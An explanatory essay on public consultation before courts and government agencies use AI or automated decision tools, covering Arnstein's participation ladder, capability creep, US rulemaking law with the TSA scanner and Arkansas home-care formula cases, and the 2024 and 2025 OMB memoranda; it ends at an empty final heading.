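# Public consultation before courts, central banks, licensing bodies and public agencies use AI

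## What does it mean to consult the public before an institution uses AI?

The Federal Court of Canada, which reviews the decisions of federal officials, has promised to consult the public before using artificial intelligence in making its judgments and orders. The Court made this promise in its *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and it also covers judges' written reasons and any other decision they make in a proceeding. Some other public bodies have taken on a similar duty voluntarily, and lawmakers have imposed one on others.

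The duty matters most for authoritative institutions, meaning bodies such as courts, central banks, licensing bodies, welfare agencies and police forces, whose decisions bind people who cannot go elsewhere. These institutions consult about automated decision tools, which are software, from a fixed formula to a language model, that makes an official decision or supplies a score, draft or recommendation for one. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets nearly the same boundary for a directive that covers about 97 federal institutions. The directive applies to a system even when an officer makes the final decision, as long as the officer worked from the system's score or summary. It does not apply to a program that only checks whether an applicant has turned 18, where the regulations set that age.

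### Consultation and its neighbours

In a public consultation, a body openly invites comments on a proposal and has to consider them, but keeps the final decision. Several other practices are mistaken for consultation.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, reserves the word "consultation" for an exchange in which officials hear people's views and report back on the outcome. A welfare agency that only announces a new fraud model on its website has informed people, not consulted them. Consultation also differs from consent, which each individual can refuse. A patient who refuses an operation does not have it, but a claimant who objects to the fraud model in a consultation will still get a score from it if the agency goes ahead. A vote is decided by counting, whereas in a consultation one letter pointing out an error in the data may carry more weight than a thousand identical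 objections.

An impact assessment is a written analysis of a tool's purpose, risks and safeguards, often prepared by the body that wants the tool. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete such an assessment and publish the results before a system goes into production, but the clause does not require anyone to ask the public for its views on them.

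*A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks eight kinds of public involvement by how much power citizens have to determine the result. Sherry Arnstein wrote it after advising Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods, on citizen participation.

| Rung | What happens | Arnstein's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Residents run the programme | A neighbourhood corporation that deals directly with its funder |
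| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold most of the votes, or a veto | In New Haven, 11 of 21 board seats |
| 6. Partnership | Residents and officials negotiate under rules neither can change alone | In Philadelphia, 5 of 11 seats and a right to review every plan |
| 5. Placation | Residents advise, and officials judge the advice | Model Cities advisory committees |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions | Attitude surveys, neighbourhood meetings, public hearings |
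| 3. Informing | Officials tell people what will happen | Pamphlets, posters, news media |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat residents' attitudes as the problem | Clean-up campaigns run through tenants' groups |
| 1. Manipulation | Officials use residents' names as a sign of support | Rubber-stamp committees |

Arnstein classed rungs 3 to 5, which include consultation, as tokenism. She thought consultation could be a legitimate step, but called it a "window-dressing ritual" on its own because nothing assures people that officials will act on what they hear. Her worst example is a meeting in New Haven, where an official told 300 residents that their presence counted as taking part in planning. He then asked for a show of hands on whether they would like a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood.

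*The Right to AI* (2025) applies the ladder to AI and argues that current practice leaves the people who use AI systems on the informing or consultation rungs at best. Practitioners use a milder scale from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), which runs from "inform" and "consult" up to "empower". It has no category for sham participation, but it attaches a promise to each level. A body that consults promises to listen, to acknowledge concerns and to explain how the public's input influenced the decision. A body that consults people but never reports back therefore fails to meet even this milder standard.

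### What each form can reveal

A body that decides to consult still has to choose how, and the choice goes a long way towards settling what it will hear.

Written comment is cheap and open to all. US federal agencies use a version called notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments and answers the significant ones before the rule becomes binding. The method is good at bringing out legal flaws, technical mistakes and the positions of organised groups, but bad at reaching people with little time. The OECD observed in its 2022 guidelines on participation that preparing a submission takes resources that ordinary citizens often lack. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), the American procedure has become dominated by repeat participants who can pay for technical engagement.

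Hearings and town-hall meetings give officials an early sense of how strongly people feel, and let people question officials face to face. They mostly draw those who already care about the subject, especially those with a complaint. Surveys reach more people, but respondents can only choose among the options they know about. Arnstein described poor mothers who, in survey after survey, asked above all for small playgrounds. Most of them did not know what else was on offer, and she thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that a free health insurance plan was possible.

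Panels of experts and interest groups can go into far more detail, but much depends on who chooses the participants. An oversight board is a standing group of residents or experts that reviews proposed tools and advises the deciding body. Its advantage over every method so far is that its members are still there a year later, when the tool may have changed. Its usual weakness is that of Arnstein's fifth rung, where members can advise indefinitely but officials decide which advice is feasible.

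For a citizens' jury, organisers select people at random so that the group broadly reflects the community, and give them time to study the question before they make recommendations. The result shows what people think once they have had a chance to understand a tool, which may be quite different from what the public thinks of it today. Juries are among the more expensive methods because of the cost of facilitators, premises and the jurors' time. Jurors also depend heavily on the evidence the organisers give them.

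### Why consult

The reason for consulting the public that is most particular to authoritative institutions is that people cannot opt out of them. A customer who dislikes one bank's credit model can try another bank, but a family cannot choose a different child-protection agency. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) describes American AI systems that determine whether families receive food assistance and whether children stay in their homes. People may also not know that a tool exists. *The Inscrutable Code* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) reports that the UK government has used at least fifty-five automated systems, and it quotes the researcher Joanna Redden's observation that people often learn of one only after something has gone wrong or a controversy has become public.

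*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports that people who heard about the efficiency gains from AI in routine government tasks trusted government more but felt they had less control. This finding doesn't show whether consulting people would restore any of their sense of control.

The people affected also know things that officials do not. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops "badly needed consumer education", in the words of the Model Cities programme's technical director. The residents explained that the shopkeepers, though they overcharged, also gave credit and advice and were often the only people in the neighbourhood who would cash a welfare cheque. The two sides dropped the education scheme and agreed to set up credit institutions instead. This happened on the rung that Arnstein distrusted, but the planners were willing to give up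 their own idea, so the rung alone does not determine whether a consultation is worthwhile.

The last main reason to consult the public is acceptance. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled on a consultation by the London borough of Haringey, which planned to cut the help that poor residents received with their local tax. Lord Wilson gave three purposes for consulting: decisions improve when somebody tests the information behind them, people feel less injustice, and consulting is democratic when a measure affects a whole community. Haringey had presented the cut as settled and asked only how to share it out. It collected 1,251 questionnaires, but the court found the consultation unlawful because the council had not mentioned other ways to cover the shortfall or explained why it had rejected them. Lord Reed, another judge, added that English common law contains no general duty to consult, although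 a promise to consult can create one.

### The case against

Consultation takes time, and delay can also harm people. Police officers spend a substantial part of their working hours on reports and administration, as *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) acknowledges, and general-purpose AI could do much of that work. The paper still recommends requiring independent evidence before a public body may use a tool. The harm from delay also depends on what is delayed. Canada's directive exempts research and laboratory testing but covers pilots whose outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. A rule like this lets engineers keep building while the public deliberates. Delay is still a strong objection to consulting on minor tools that are easy to withdraw.

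Another objection is that the subject is too technical for the public. Arnstein describes a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, where black residents noticed that officials proposed four playgrounds for the white district and two for the black one. An official replied with a long explanation about costs per square foot. Most of those present did not follow it, and they endorsed the plan, although federal observers in the room could see that fairer options existed within the budget. The technical explanation obscured a simple question about who gets what. Many disputes over automated tools involve similar questions, such as who bears the errors and who can appeal. The OECD argues more generally that members of parliament are not specialists in most of what they vote on either, and that citizens cope with complexity when organisers give them time and access to experts.

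The remaining problem is that the answers are unrepresentative, and few people respond. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) reports that national calls for comment on AI policy drew 510 responses in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia. Treating these responses as a poll would be a mistake. The problem matters much less when officials use a consultation to find mistakes and missing options, because an argument can be sound even if the person making it is not representative of the public.

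Some people who favour participation make a harsher criticism. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* argues that public agencies have become very good at documenting what communities tell them without letting it constrain what they do. If that is right, a badly designed consultation may be worse than none, because it gives the agency a record of having listened.

### Capability creep

Even a good consultation covers a tool only as it exists at the time. Capability creep happens when a tool grows, after approval, beyond what the institution consulted the public about. The tool can become more powerful, use more data, gain more users, serve new purposes or carry more weight in decisions.

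The older term is function creep. Bert-Jaap Koops, a legal scholar, found that hundreds of publications a year used it and that nobody had analysed it. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defined it as a change in what a data-processing system properly does, one that is "imperceptibly transformative" and for that reason open to dispute. The important word is "imperceptibly". Each step looks like more of the same, and only afterwards do people notice that the system has become a different kind of thing. Function creep usually refers to new uses. Capability creep also takes in a tool that keeps its official use and simply becomes much stronger at it, or much more influential. There are six common routes:

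- A stronger model inside the same tool: a supplier replaces the language model behind a drafting assistant, and the screen looks exactly as before.
- New data: a fraud score that once drew on benefit records starts to draw on vehicle records as well.
- New users: one government department hands its system to another, which runs it on a different service.
- A new purpose: an employer turns the system that lets workers through the gate into a check on their attendance, an example the AI Now Institute gives.
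- Advice that becomes decisive: caseworkers who used to weigh a score against the file stop opening the file.
- A pilot that becomes permanent: the Federal Court announced in December 2023 that it would pilot AI translation of its decisions, and by September 2025 the translators were using such tools as part of their work.

The translation example is mild, since human translators still do the work and the court's promise concerns judgments, but it shows that a pilot can become regular practice with little formality. A tool's advice can gain influence just as informally. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards define automated decision-making through six roles for the computer, including summarising options, recommending a single outcome, carrying out a decision unless a human overrides it, and deciding alone. If staff become busier or more trusting, a tool can move from one of these roles to another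 without any change to its code.

The Canadian guide does not count security patches, routine maintenance or retraining that does not significantly affect what a system can do as creep. It treats a system as new when a department upgrades the system's analytical capabilities, applies it to a different population or uses it for another service. The department must then update its impact assessment. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for cities, under which the public would have to authorise a system again if it were given a new objective, population or type of decision.

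### Four tests

English case law offers a starting point for judging a consultation. In the Haringey case, the Supreme Court endorsed four requirements: the authority must consult while its proposal is still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow adequate time, and conscientiously take the answers into account. These requirements concern how the consultation is run, so finding out whether it limited an automated decision tool also requires asking about the tool.

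1. Did the consultation come before use? The date that counts is that of the first real decision the tool influenced. A pilot on actual applicants is already use, whatever the official launch date.
2. Did it change the tool? The evidence is a difference between the proposal and what the institution adopted, with a reason that traces back to the comments. An unchanged tool does not prove a sham, since the comments may have supported it, but the institution should then be able to show how it answered the objections.
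3. Could it have stopped the tool? A signed contract suggests that it could not. A rule that makes consultation a precondition helps only a little, because an institution can satisfy it and proceed regardless. The best evidence is a proposal that the institution withdrew.
4. Did the limits it set last? This means comparing the tool in use some years later with the description the public saw, along each of the six routes.

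The English requirements do not help with the fourth test because they stop applying once the authority makes its decision. A consultation can meet all of them without limiting what the tool later becomes.

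## What happens when an agency skips a consultation the law requires?

Haringey consulted its residents badly, but agencies that adopt an automated decision tool often don't consult anyone about it, because the officials who buy it think of software as equipment. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires notice and comment for rules made by federal agencies, and state laws impose similar duties on state agencies. Whether these duties cover a piece of software therefore depends largely on whether software can contain a rule.

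### When software contains a rule

The Act defines a rule broadly, as any agency statement that will apply in the future and that carries out, interprets or sets law or policy. The law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated benefits systems fit this definition, because the code determines in advance how the agency will treat a large number of people. Suppose a welfare agency prints a table that gives everyone in one category 30 hours of care a week. The table is a rule, and the agency normally has to publish it for comment. If a programmer enters the same table into a computer instead, applicants get the same 30 hours but can no longer read the table.

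Citron also argues that programmers make rules by accident. Colorado's automated benefits system asked people applying for food stamps whether they were beggars, and a programming error imposed income and asset limits on breast cancer patients, in breach of federal and state law. In Citron's view, an agency can adopt a rule without meaning to, because courts look at what agencies do. In one case, a federal appeals court found that an agency had adopted a binding rule because it had followed its own policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases. But officials there had written the policy down and knew they were following it, so the precedent covers a hidden bug only by analogy. It is a much better fit for a formula that officials chose on purpose.

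Citron concedes that no agency could consult on each of the thousands of small interpretations that every program involves. Correcting a plain mistake also needs no rulemaking. The duty to consult arises where the code goes beyond a fair reading of the existing rule. Outsiders can rarely tell where that happens, because vendors treat the code as their property.

*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) explains why agencies so rarely notice the problem. Agencies acquire machine-learning systems under purchasing law, which focuses on price and fair bidding and generally lets only competing vendors bring a challenge. Yet the vendor usually makes the policy decisions about what the system should predict, which data it should learn from and how many false alarms are acceptable. When a Wisconsin defendant challenged the risk score used at his sentencing, even the state's highest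 court could not establish how the software used gender. Mulligan and Bamberger also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records on six algorithmic programs. Only one jurisdiction supplied both the algorithm and the details of its development. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that policymaking continues after the agency has bought a machine-learning system, because the system can change as it learns.

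A small change to software settings can have the effect of a new rule. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, by the data scientist Eli Talbert (2026), describes how the US immigration enforcement agency, without formal rulemaking, removed the option of recommending release from the software that assesses detainees. One study estimated that this halved the number of releases. Talbert would require agencies to consider notice and comment only for material changes to systems that officials must use, that close off lawful lines of reasoning and that produce the record a court later reviews. This is narrower than Citron's position and probably easier for a court to apply, but it would miss an optional tool that staff follow out of habit.

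### The exceptions agencies invoke

An agency that has skipped notice and comment will usually claim at least one of the Act's exceptions. These cover rules about an agency's own organisation and procedure, interpretative rules that explain what existing law means, and general statements of policy that do not bind anyone. An agency may also skip the process for "good cause", when it finds that consulting would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. A separate exemption covers public benefits, but Congress and federal agencies have overridden it for food stamps and for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

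The litigation over airport body scanners tested the first three. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens American air passengers, began using scanners in 2007 on people it had selected for a further check. In 2009 it tried them as the main check at a few airports, and early in 2010 it decided to do the same everywhere. By the end of 2010 it was running 486 machines at 78 airports. More than 30 organisations had asked the agency in May 2009 to stop and to hold a 90-day public rulemaking. The agency responded to their privacy and health concerns but ignored the request for a rulemaking. One of the organisations, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), went to court in July 2010.

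In *Electronic Privacy Information, et al v. DHS, et al* (2011), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected all three of the TSA's excuses for skipping consultation. The TSA is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

The TSA said that it had only changed its internal procedure, since passengers had always had to pass a checkpoint. The judges disagreed, because a machine that produces an image of an unclothed passenger intrudes on privacy in a way that a metal detector does not. The TSA also said that it was merely interpreting a statute that told it to develop and test new detection technology, but the judges noted that the statute did not require scanners as the main check. Otherwise, they reasoned, an agency could issue a regulation as broad as its statute and then impose any specific obligation it liked, without consultation, by calling it an interpretation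 of the two. Finally, the TSA called its decision a general statement of policy. The judges found it absurd to suggest that the decision did not bind anybody, since passengers have to comply with whatever screening is in place on the day.

An agency defending a scoring tool would probably make the same excuses: the score is part of the internal workflow, it applies criteria already in the law, and staff can override it. The last is the most promising, but only if staff depart from the score in practice. A log showing that caseworkers followed it in 292 of 300 cases would be strong evidence that the agency had adopted a rule.

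### The Arkansas home-care formula

In Arkansas, staff could not override the formula. ARChoices, a Medicaid programme, pays for carers who help people dress, bathe and eat at home. It accepts only people disabled enough to qualify for a nursing home. Until 2016, nurses at the state's Department of Human Services used their judgment to decide how many hours of care each person needed. The maximum was about 48 hours a week in the programme for older people and 56 in the one for younger people, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas, a non-profit law firm.

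The Arkansas Department of Human Services had used an electronic assessment since 2013, at first only to decide who was eligible. On 1 January 2016 it merged the two programmes into ARChoices and coupled the assessment to a formula called Resource Utilization Groups. The formula sorted people into groups by their diagnoses and their answers about their needs, and most groups were allotted fewer than 40 hours of care a week (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care*, 2018). The assessment now also determined how much care people got, which was capability creep by two of its routes, since the tool gained a new purpose and its advice became decisive.

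In late 2015, the department had published a notice of the ARChoices rules that left out the new method of setting hours. It also wrote to participants that they would keep receiving "the same services".

Seven recipients sued in January 2017. They alleged that the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. They also described going without food, remaining in soiled clothing and facing a greater risk of falls, according to the legal research service Midpage. Among recipients assessed by May 2016, 47% lost hours, 43% gained hours and 10% saw no change, according to Legal Aid figures reported in Andy Davis's *Judge: End care-hours setup* (2018). Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who brought the case, later said that the formula had taken most recipients from about eight hours of care a day to about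 five. That is hard to reconcile with Legal Aid's own figures, although they cover only the first few months.

The case for consultation is stronger because the department was moving hours from some disabled people to others, and whether to do that is a policy question. The people who gained hours had as much reason to comment as the people who lost them.

In February 2017 the circuit court in Pulaski County stopped the department from cutting the seven plaintiffs' hours, but everyone else stayed on the formula. The state Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order that November. It agreed that money could not repair the harm, that the plaintiffs would probably win their claim that the notice was inadequate, and that they did not have to go through the department's own appeals first.

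On 14 May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department had failed to give proper notice. He barred it from using the formula for anyone until it had "properly promulgated" a rule, meaning adopted one by the required steps. Arkansas law normally requires at least 30 days' notice and a chance to comment, but an agency can skip both for up to 120 days if it finds an "imminent peril" to public health, safety or welfare, or if it must comply with a federal law.

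The department took this shortcut within three days. On 17 May it presented legislators with an emergency rule containing the same formula, and they approved it. The next day it told the judge that it had complied with his order. Griffen suspended the rule on 21 May and two days later held the department in contempt of court. *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* (Davis, 2018) quotes his description of the rule as "a manufactured emergency". Strong evidence for that came from Rose Naff, the official who had signed the justification. She testified that she knew of no facts showing an imminent peril, and that the department would not lose federal money for people already on the programme. As punishment Griffen ordered the department to publish monthly figures on the people it was assessing, and he referred its lawyers to the committee that disciplines attorneys.

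On 18 April 2019, eleven months after the contempt finding, the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed it by five votes to two in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* (2019). A court can hold a party in contempt only for breaking the express terms of an order, and Griffen's order had required a properly promulgated rule without specifying notice and comment. The statute allows emergency rulemaking, and the majority found it enough that the department had given written reasons and legislators had accepted them, whatever Griffen thought of those reasons. Chief Justice Dan Kemp wrote in dissent that the real question was whether the department should have used the emergency procedure at all for a method the judge had just forbidden. The dissent gives the better account of what happened, but the majority's reading of the order is fair, and a judge who wants a public comment period would do well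 to require one explicitly.

By then the department had held its consultation. It had dropped its plan for a permanent rule after the contempt hearing, and in June 2018 it asked Griffen whether it could start again. It held five public hearings in July. Disabled recipients testified to legislators that the formula had left them with too little care, and the public health committees of both houses recommended against approving the rule. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the subcommittee responsible approved the rule anyway on 18 September. The subcommittee's chairman, Kim Hammer, told the recipients that the formula was "not the system we want". On 8 October Griffen lifted his ban, and the department put the formula back into use.

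The department soon replaced its assessment method. In December 2018 legislators approved rules for a new one, which the department began using in January 2019. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that by April, Legal Aid had heard from about 30 people who had lost their place on the programme because their needs were rated too great or not great enough under the new method.

The consultation did poorly on the four tests, with one exception. It came two and a half years after the formula was first used and did not change it. It may have hastened the formula's replacement, since Hammer credited the recipients' "intense pressure", but department officials said at the time that they were already working on a new system. Legislators had the power to stop the formula, and two committees urged them to use it, but by September a refusal would have prolonged a freeze on new care. Any limits in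 the October rule lasted less than three months. The exception is that the department put the replacement method to legislators in a separate set of rules, whereas its 2015 notice had left out the earlier method.

The new rules did not prevent another dispute. Three recipients complained that, after a computerised assessment, the department had cut or ended their care while their appeals were still pending. All three went without home care for several months. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* describes the 2023 settlement, which gave each plaintiff $120,000 and put the remaining $100,000 towards legal costs. The department also agreed to continue benefits automatically during an appeal, unless the person opts out, and to extend the time to appeal from 30 to 35 days. The case rested on each person's constitutional right to due process, not on whether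 the department had consulted the public.

### The scanners that stayed on

The D.C. Circuit found that the TSA had broken the law but, unlike Judge Griffen, let the agency continue. It left the scanners running because stopping them "would severely disrupt an essential security operation". Under this remedy, which American lawyers call remand without vacatur, the court sends the decision back to the agency for the missing procedure but leaves it in force meanwhile. The judges told the TSA to act promptly.

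A year after the court's order, the TSA had taken no action, according to the timeline in *CEI Sues over TSA's Body Scanners* by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that joined the dispute. The TSA published its proposal in March 2013 and took comments until 24 June. By October 2015 it had still not issued a final rule, and the court gave it 30 days to submit a schedule, according to EPIC's *D.C. Circuit Orders TSA to Produce Schedule for Final Rule* (2015). The final rule appeared on 3 March 2016, more than four and a half years after the court's order and about six years after the decision to put scanners everywhere.

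The comments came from private citizens, industry associations, advocacy groups and non-profit organisations. Some people with metal implants preferred the machines to a pat-down. Others wrote that they had stopped flying. TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016) sets out the changes that followed. The agency replaced its proposed definition of a scanner with the one Congress enacted in 2012, because commenters had called the proposed version too broad. In response to requests for privacy safeguards, the rule now requires software that shows the same generic outline for every passenger and marks where an officer should search. The agency also added an analysis estimating that the scanners would have to prevent one attack about every 5 to 24 years to cover their cost, depending on the size of the aircraft.

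Most of this was only a small concession. Congress had already required the privacy software in 2012, and every scanner in use had had it since May 2013, before the comment period closed, so the regulation gave passengers nothing new at the checkpoint. It does make the safeguard a little harder to remove, since the TSA would have to go through rulemaking again as well as get round the statute. The break-even analysis was new, but it could hardly have led the agency to abandon the machines. The agency put the cost of the programme at $2.1 billion for 2008 to 2017, and seven of those ten years had passed when it made the estimate.

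Passengers ended up with less freedom to refuse a scanner. In 2011 the court had noted that no passenger had to go through one, because anyone could choose a pat-down. According to EPIC's timeline, the TSA claimed the power to refuse that choice after EPIC had submitted its comments, and under the final rule passengers "may generally" decline a scanner. EPIC and the Competitive Enterprise Institute sued again, and one of the challengers argued that the final rule had strayed too far from the proposal. American courts require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so that the public has a fair chance to comment. In *Competitive Enterprise Institute, et al., v. DHS* (2017), the D.C. Circuit found that the rule met this test because the proposal had put the pat-down option in issue. The court decided the whole case in a short unpublished judgment and deferred to the agency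 on national security.

The department's chief privacy officer had written three privacy impact assessments before the TSA extended the use of scanners for main screening from six airports to every airport. She did not write another for the extension. In 2011 the judges inferred from this that she thought the earlier ones were still adequate. That inference was generous, because it allowed an assessment of a small trial to stand for a national programme.

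### The English test for a fair consultation

English courts would have looked harder at the timing. In *Moseley v Haringey*, the UK Supreme Court endorsed four requirements for consultation, known as the Gunning principles after a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. The TSA could not have claimed that its proposal was still at a formative stage, as the principles require, because it already had hundreds of machines in place. The Arkansas hearings of July 2018 would have been doubtful too, since the department maintained throughout that the federal terms of the programme required the formula. The department's 2015 notice would have failed because it gave too little information.

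An English agency has no general duty to consult, but if it chooses to, it must meet these requirements. An agency that installs a tool without consulting anyone may therefore face less legal risk than one that consults badly.

The closest English authority on a computer model is a 2008 ruling about dementia drugs. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments are worth paying for, consulted on restricting the drugs and gave the manufacturers a read-only copy of the spreadsheet behind its calculations. Eisai, one of the manufacturers, wanted a copy it could run, and the Court of Appeal held that fairness required NICE to supply one because consultees could not otherwise test the model properly. NICE was using the model to write general guidance rather than to decide individual cases, so the ruling does not settle what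 a welfare claimant could demand. But it reads the requirement of adequate information broadly, and comes close to Citron's proposal that vendors should release the source code of decision systems. Lawyers for disabled claimants could have used a working copy of the Arkansas formula to show within days which diagnoses lost hours.

### What a court can order

Judges in these cases enforced the required procedure but mostly did not interfere with the agency's decision. A judge can see from the documents whether a notice mentioned a formula, but has neither the expertise nor the mandate to decide whether a particular diagnosis should carry 30 hours of care or 50, a question legislators gave to the department. The agency can usually satisfy the court's order by following the correct procedure and then adopting the same tool, as Arkansas did in October 2018.

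American courts can also strike down a decision as "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that the agency did not reason its way to it. Mulligan and Bamberger want to make more use of this standard, arguing that an agency which leaves the design choices to its vendor has not reasoned about them. A court that accepted this argument could reject more tools, but it still could not design a better one. Citron's remedies apply to the tool itself. Independent experts would write test cases with known answers, including odd and difficult ones, and the agency would run them before launch, during the roll-out and every time its policy changed. Citron admits that this would lack the broad participation of a public comment period. Unlike notice and comment, however, the testing would continue after approval.

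Settlements can go further than judgments because the parties can agree to things no statute requires. Under the 2023 agreement, the Arkansas department must meet Legal Aid at least once a quarter and report the number of appeals. This gives an outside body a regular view of how the programme treats people, although the reports cover only appeals and Legal Aid needs enough staff to follow them up.

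Every order also has drawbacks, and the choice of remedy determines who bears them. Under the scanner ruling, passengers kept going through machines that the TSA had installed unlawfully until the agency completed the required procedure, and the ruling gave it little reason to hurry. In *Moseley*, the UK Supreme Court declared Haringey's consultation unlawful but declined to order a new one, so the poor residents who paid more local tax got only a declaration. The first Arkansas order protected seven people and left thousands on the formula for another fifteen months.

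Judge Griffen's order of May 2018 protected everyone already on the programme from further cuts, but it harmed people trying to join. The department said it no longer had a lawful way to award hours, and it stopped assessing people. The figures it gave the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette and later released show how the backlog grew.

| 2018 | Applicants waiting for an award of hours | Participants overdue for their yearly reassessment |
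|---|---|---|
| 11 June | 870 | 1,360 |
| 31 August | 1,869 | 2,411 |
| 8 October | almost 2,400 | more than 2,800 |

Luke Mattingly, who ran an agency for older people in central Arkansas, agreed with the critics that the cuts were wrong. He also pointed out that some people were ending up in nursing homes because they had no hours of care. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported his argument that even 30 hours would make a great difference to somebody who had none.

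Whether the freeze was necessary is disputed. De Liban argued throughout that nurses could go back to using their judgment. In June 2018 a federal official wrote that his agency, which funds about 70% of the programme, would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". De Liban replied that the state had asked a slanted question and that federal regulations did not require an algorithm. But the old programmes had expired when ARChoices began, so by the time a court looked at the formula, the department could present it as the only approved way of giving anyone care. An agency that keeps its previous method available until the public has commented on the new one can return to it after losing in court. Running two methods side by side costs money, and the federal terms may have ruled it out in Arkansas. Without a fallback, though, an agency can argue that an unlawful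 tool should stay in use because switching it off would harm the people who most need the service.

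## Which government AI policies require consultation before use?

Notice and comment covers a tool only if the software contains a rule. A few governments' policies on their own use of AI also require agencies to consult the public. The United States had the clearest requirement, which took full effect on 1 December 2024, but the government withdrew it four months later.

### What the 2024 memorandum required

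In 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The memorandum covered "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI but required consultation only for the rights-impacting kind. AI was rights-impacting when its output was a principal basis for a decision that affected people's rights, such as a denial of benefits.

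Before an agency started using such a tool, it had to consult the affected communities and, where appropriate, ask the wider public for feedback. For tools already in use, the deadline was 1 December 2024. The agency also had to ask people about its safeguards, such as how they could opt out of the AI and have a human handle their case. If the feedback led the agency to conclude that the AI would do more harm than good, it "should not use the AI". An agency that missed the deadline had to stop using the tool until it had completed these steps.

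The memorandum made consultation a soft precondition. The agency weighed the harm itself, and the word "should" left it some room to go ahead anyway. Acceptable methods included public hearings, watching people try out the screens, and customer feedback after a transaction, which an agency can hardly collect before a tool is in use. The duty also covered tools that officials would rather not discuss. Where an agency could not practically consult the targets of a fraud or criminal investigation, the memorandum suggested consulting a representative group instead.

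### What the commenters changed

OMB also consulted the public about the memorandum itself. It published a draft with eight questions on 1 November 2023, took comments until 5 December, and refused a few requests for more time. It received 208 written submissions, according to its reply, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024).

Some commenters thought agencies' chief AI officers had too much freedom to waive the safeguards. OMB responded by requiring those officers to recertify each waiver every year and to publish a summary with the reason for it. After comments about police use of facial recognition, OMB added biometric identification of suspects and of people in public places to its list of uses presumed to affect rights. It also clarified that agencies must consult federal employees affected by their AI.

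Other changes limited the duty. OMB clarified that negative feedback alone did not oblige an agency to stop using a tool, because the agency had to reach its own conclusion about the harm. It also moved the compliance deadline from 1 August to 1 December 2024, since many commenters thought August was too soon.

OMB refused some of the larger requests. Commenters wanted agencies to publish documentation of their AI, including source code and training data, and to take comments on it. OMB replied that existing laws already limit what agencies may publish. Communities could therefore end up commenting on a tool without seeing how it worked, much like the manufacturer in the English dementia drugs case. OMB also declined to ban particular uses, such as predictive policing, or to tie agencies' budgets to compliance.

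OMB also declined to extend the safeguards to state programmes that run on federal money, such as home care in Arkansas. The Arkansas formula would probably have been exempt anyway, because OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

OMB held this consultation before it adopted the policy, and the comments led it to change the text. The duty to consult did not last, but the changes that commenters won on waivers remain.

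### What the 2025 memorandum requires

On 3 April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced M-24-10 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21. Federal agencies were still applying it in late 2026. M-25-21 merged the two earlier groups into one, high-impact AI, which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety.

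| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Rights-impacting | High-impact, which includes AI that affects safety |
| What the agency must do | "must consult affected communities" and, where appropriate, seek public feedback | Where appropriate, "provide an option for end users and the public to submit feedback" |
| When | Before use begins | No fixed point |
| What people comment on | The AI and the agency's safeguards | The AI |
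| If the feedback shows more harm than good | The agency "should not use the AI" | The feedback clause sets no consequence |
| Methods, such as hearings and usability tests | Agencies "must take appropriate steps" | OMB recommends such steps |

The heading of the new clause still begins with "Consult", but the agency no longer has to approach the people affected, as the 2024 text required. It only has to give them a way to get in touch. A form on a website may be enough, although people who don't know that a tool exists won't look for the form.

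The clause mentions the design, development and use of the AI, so an agency may still take feedback early. But OMB set no deadline for feedback, whereas the same list requires agencies to test a high-impact tool and complete an impact assessment before they deploy it. The memorandum also does not define "end users", so its meaning is uncertain. The user of a face-matching app is normally the officer holding the phone, and the person in the photograph counts only as a member of the public.

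The new version has some advantages. It covers tools that affect safety, and a feedback channel can stay open for years after a hearing would have ended. Agencies must still stop using a high-impact tool that lacks the required safeguards. But OMB and the agencies themselves enforce this rule. OMB noted that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so a claimant could not rely on it to demand a consultation.

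### The ways out

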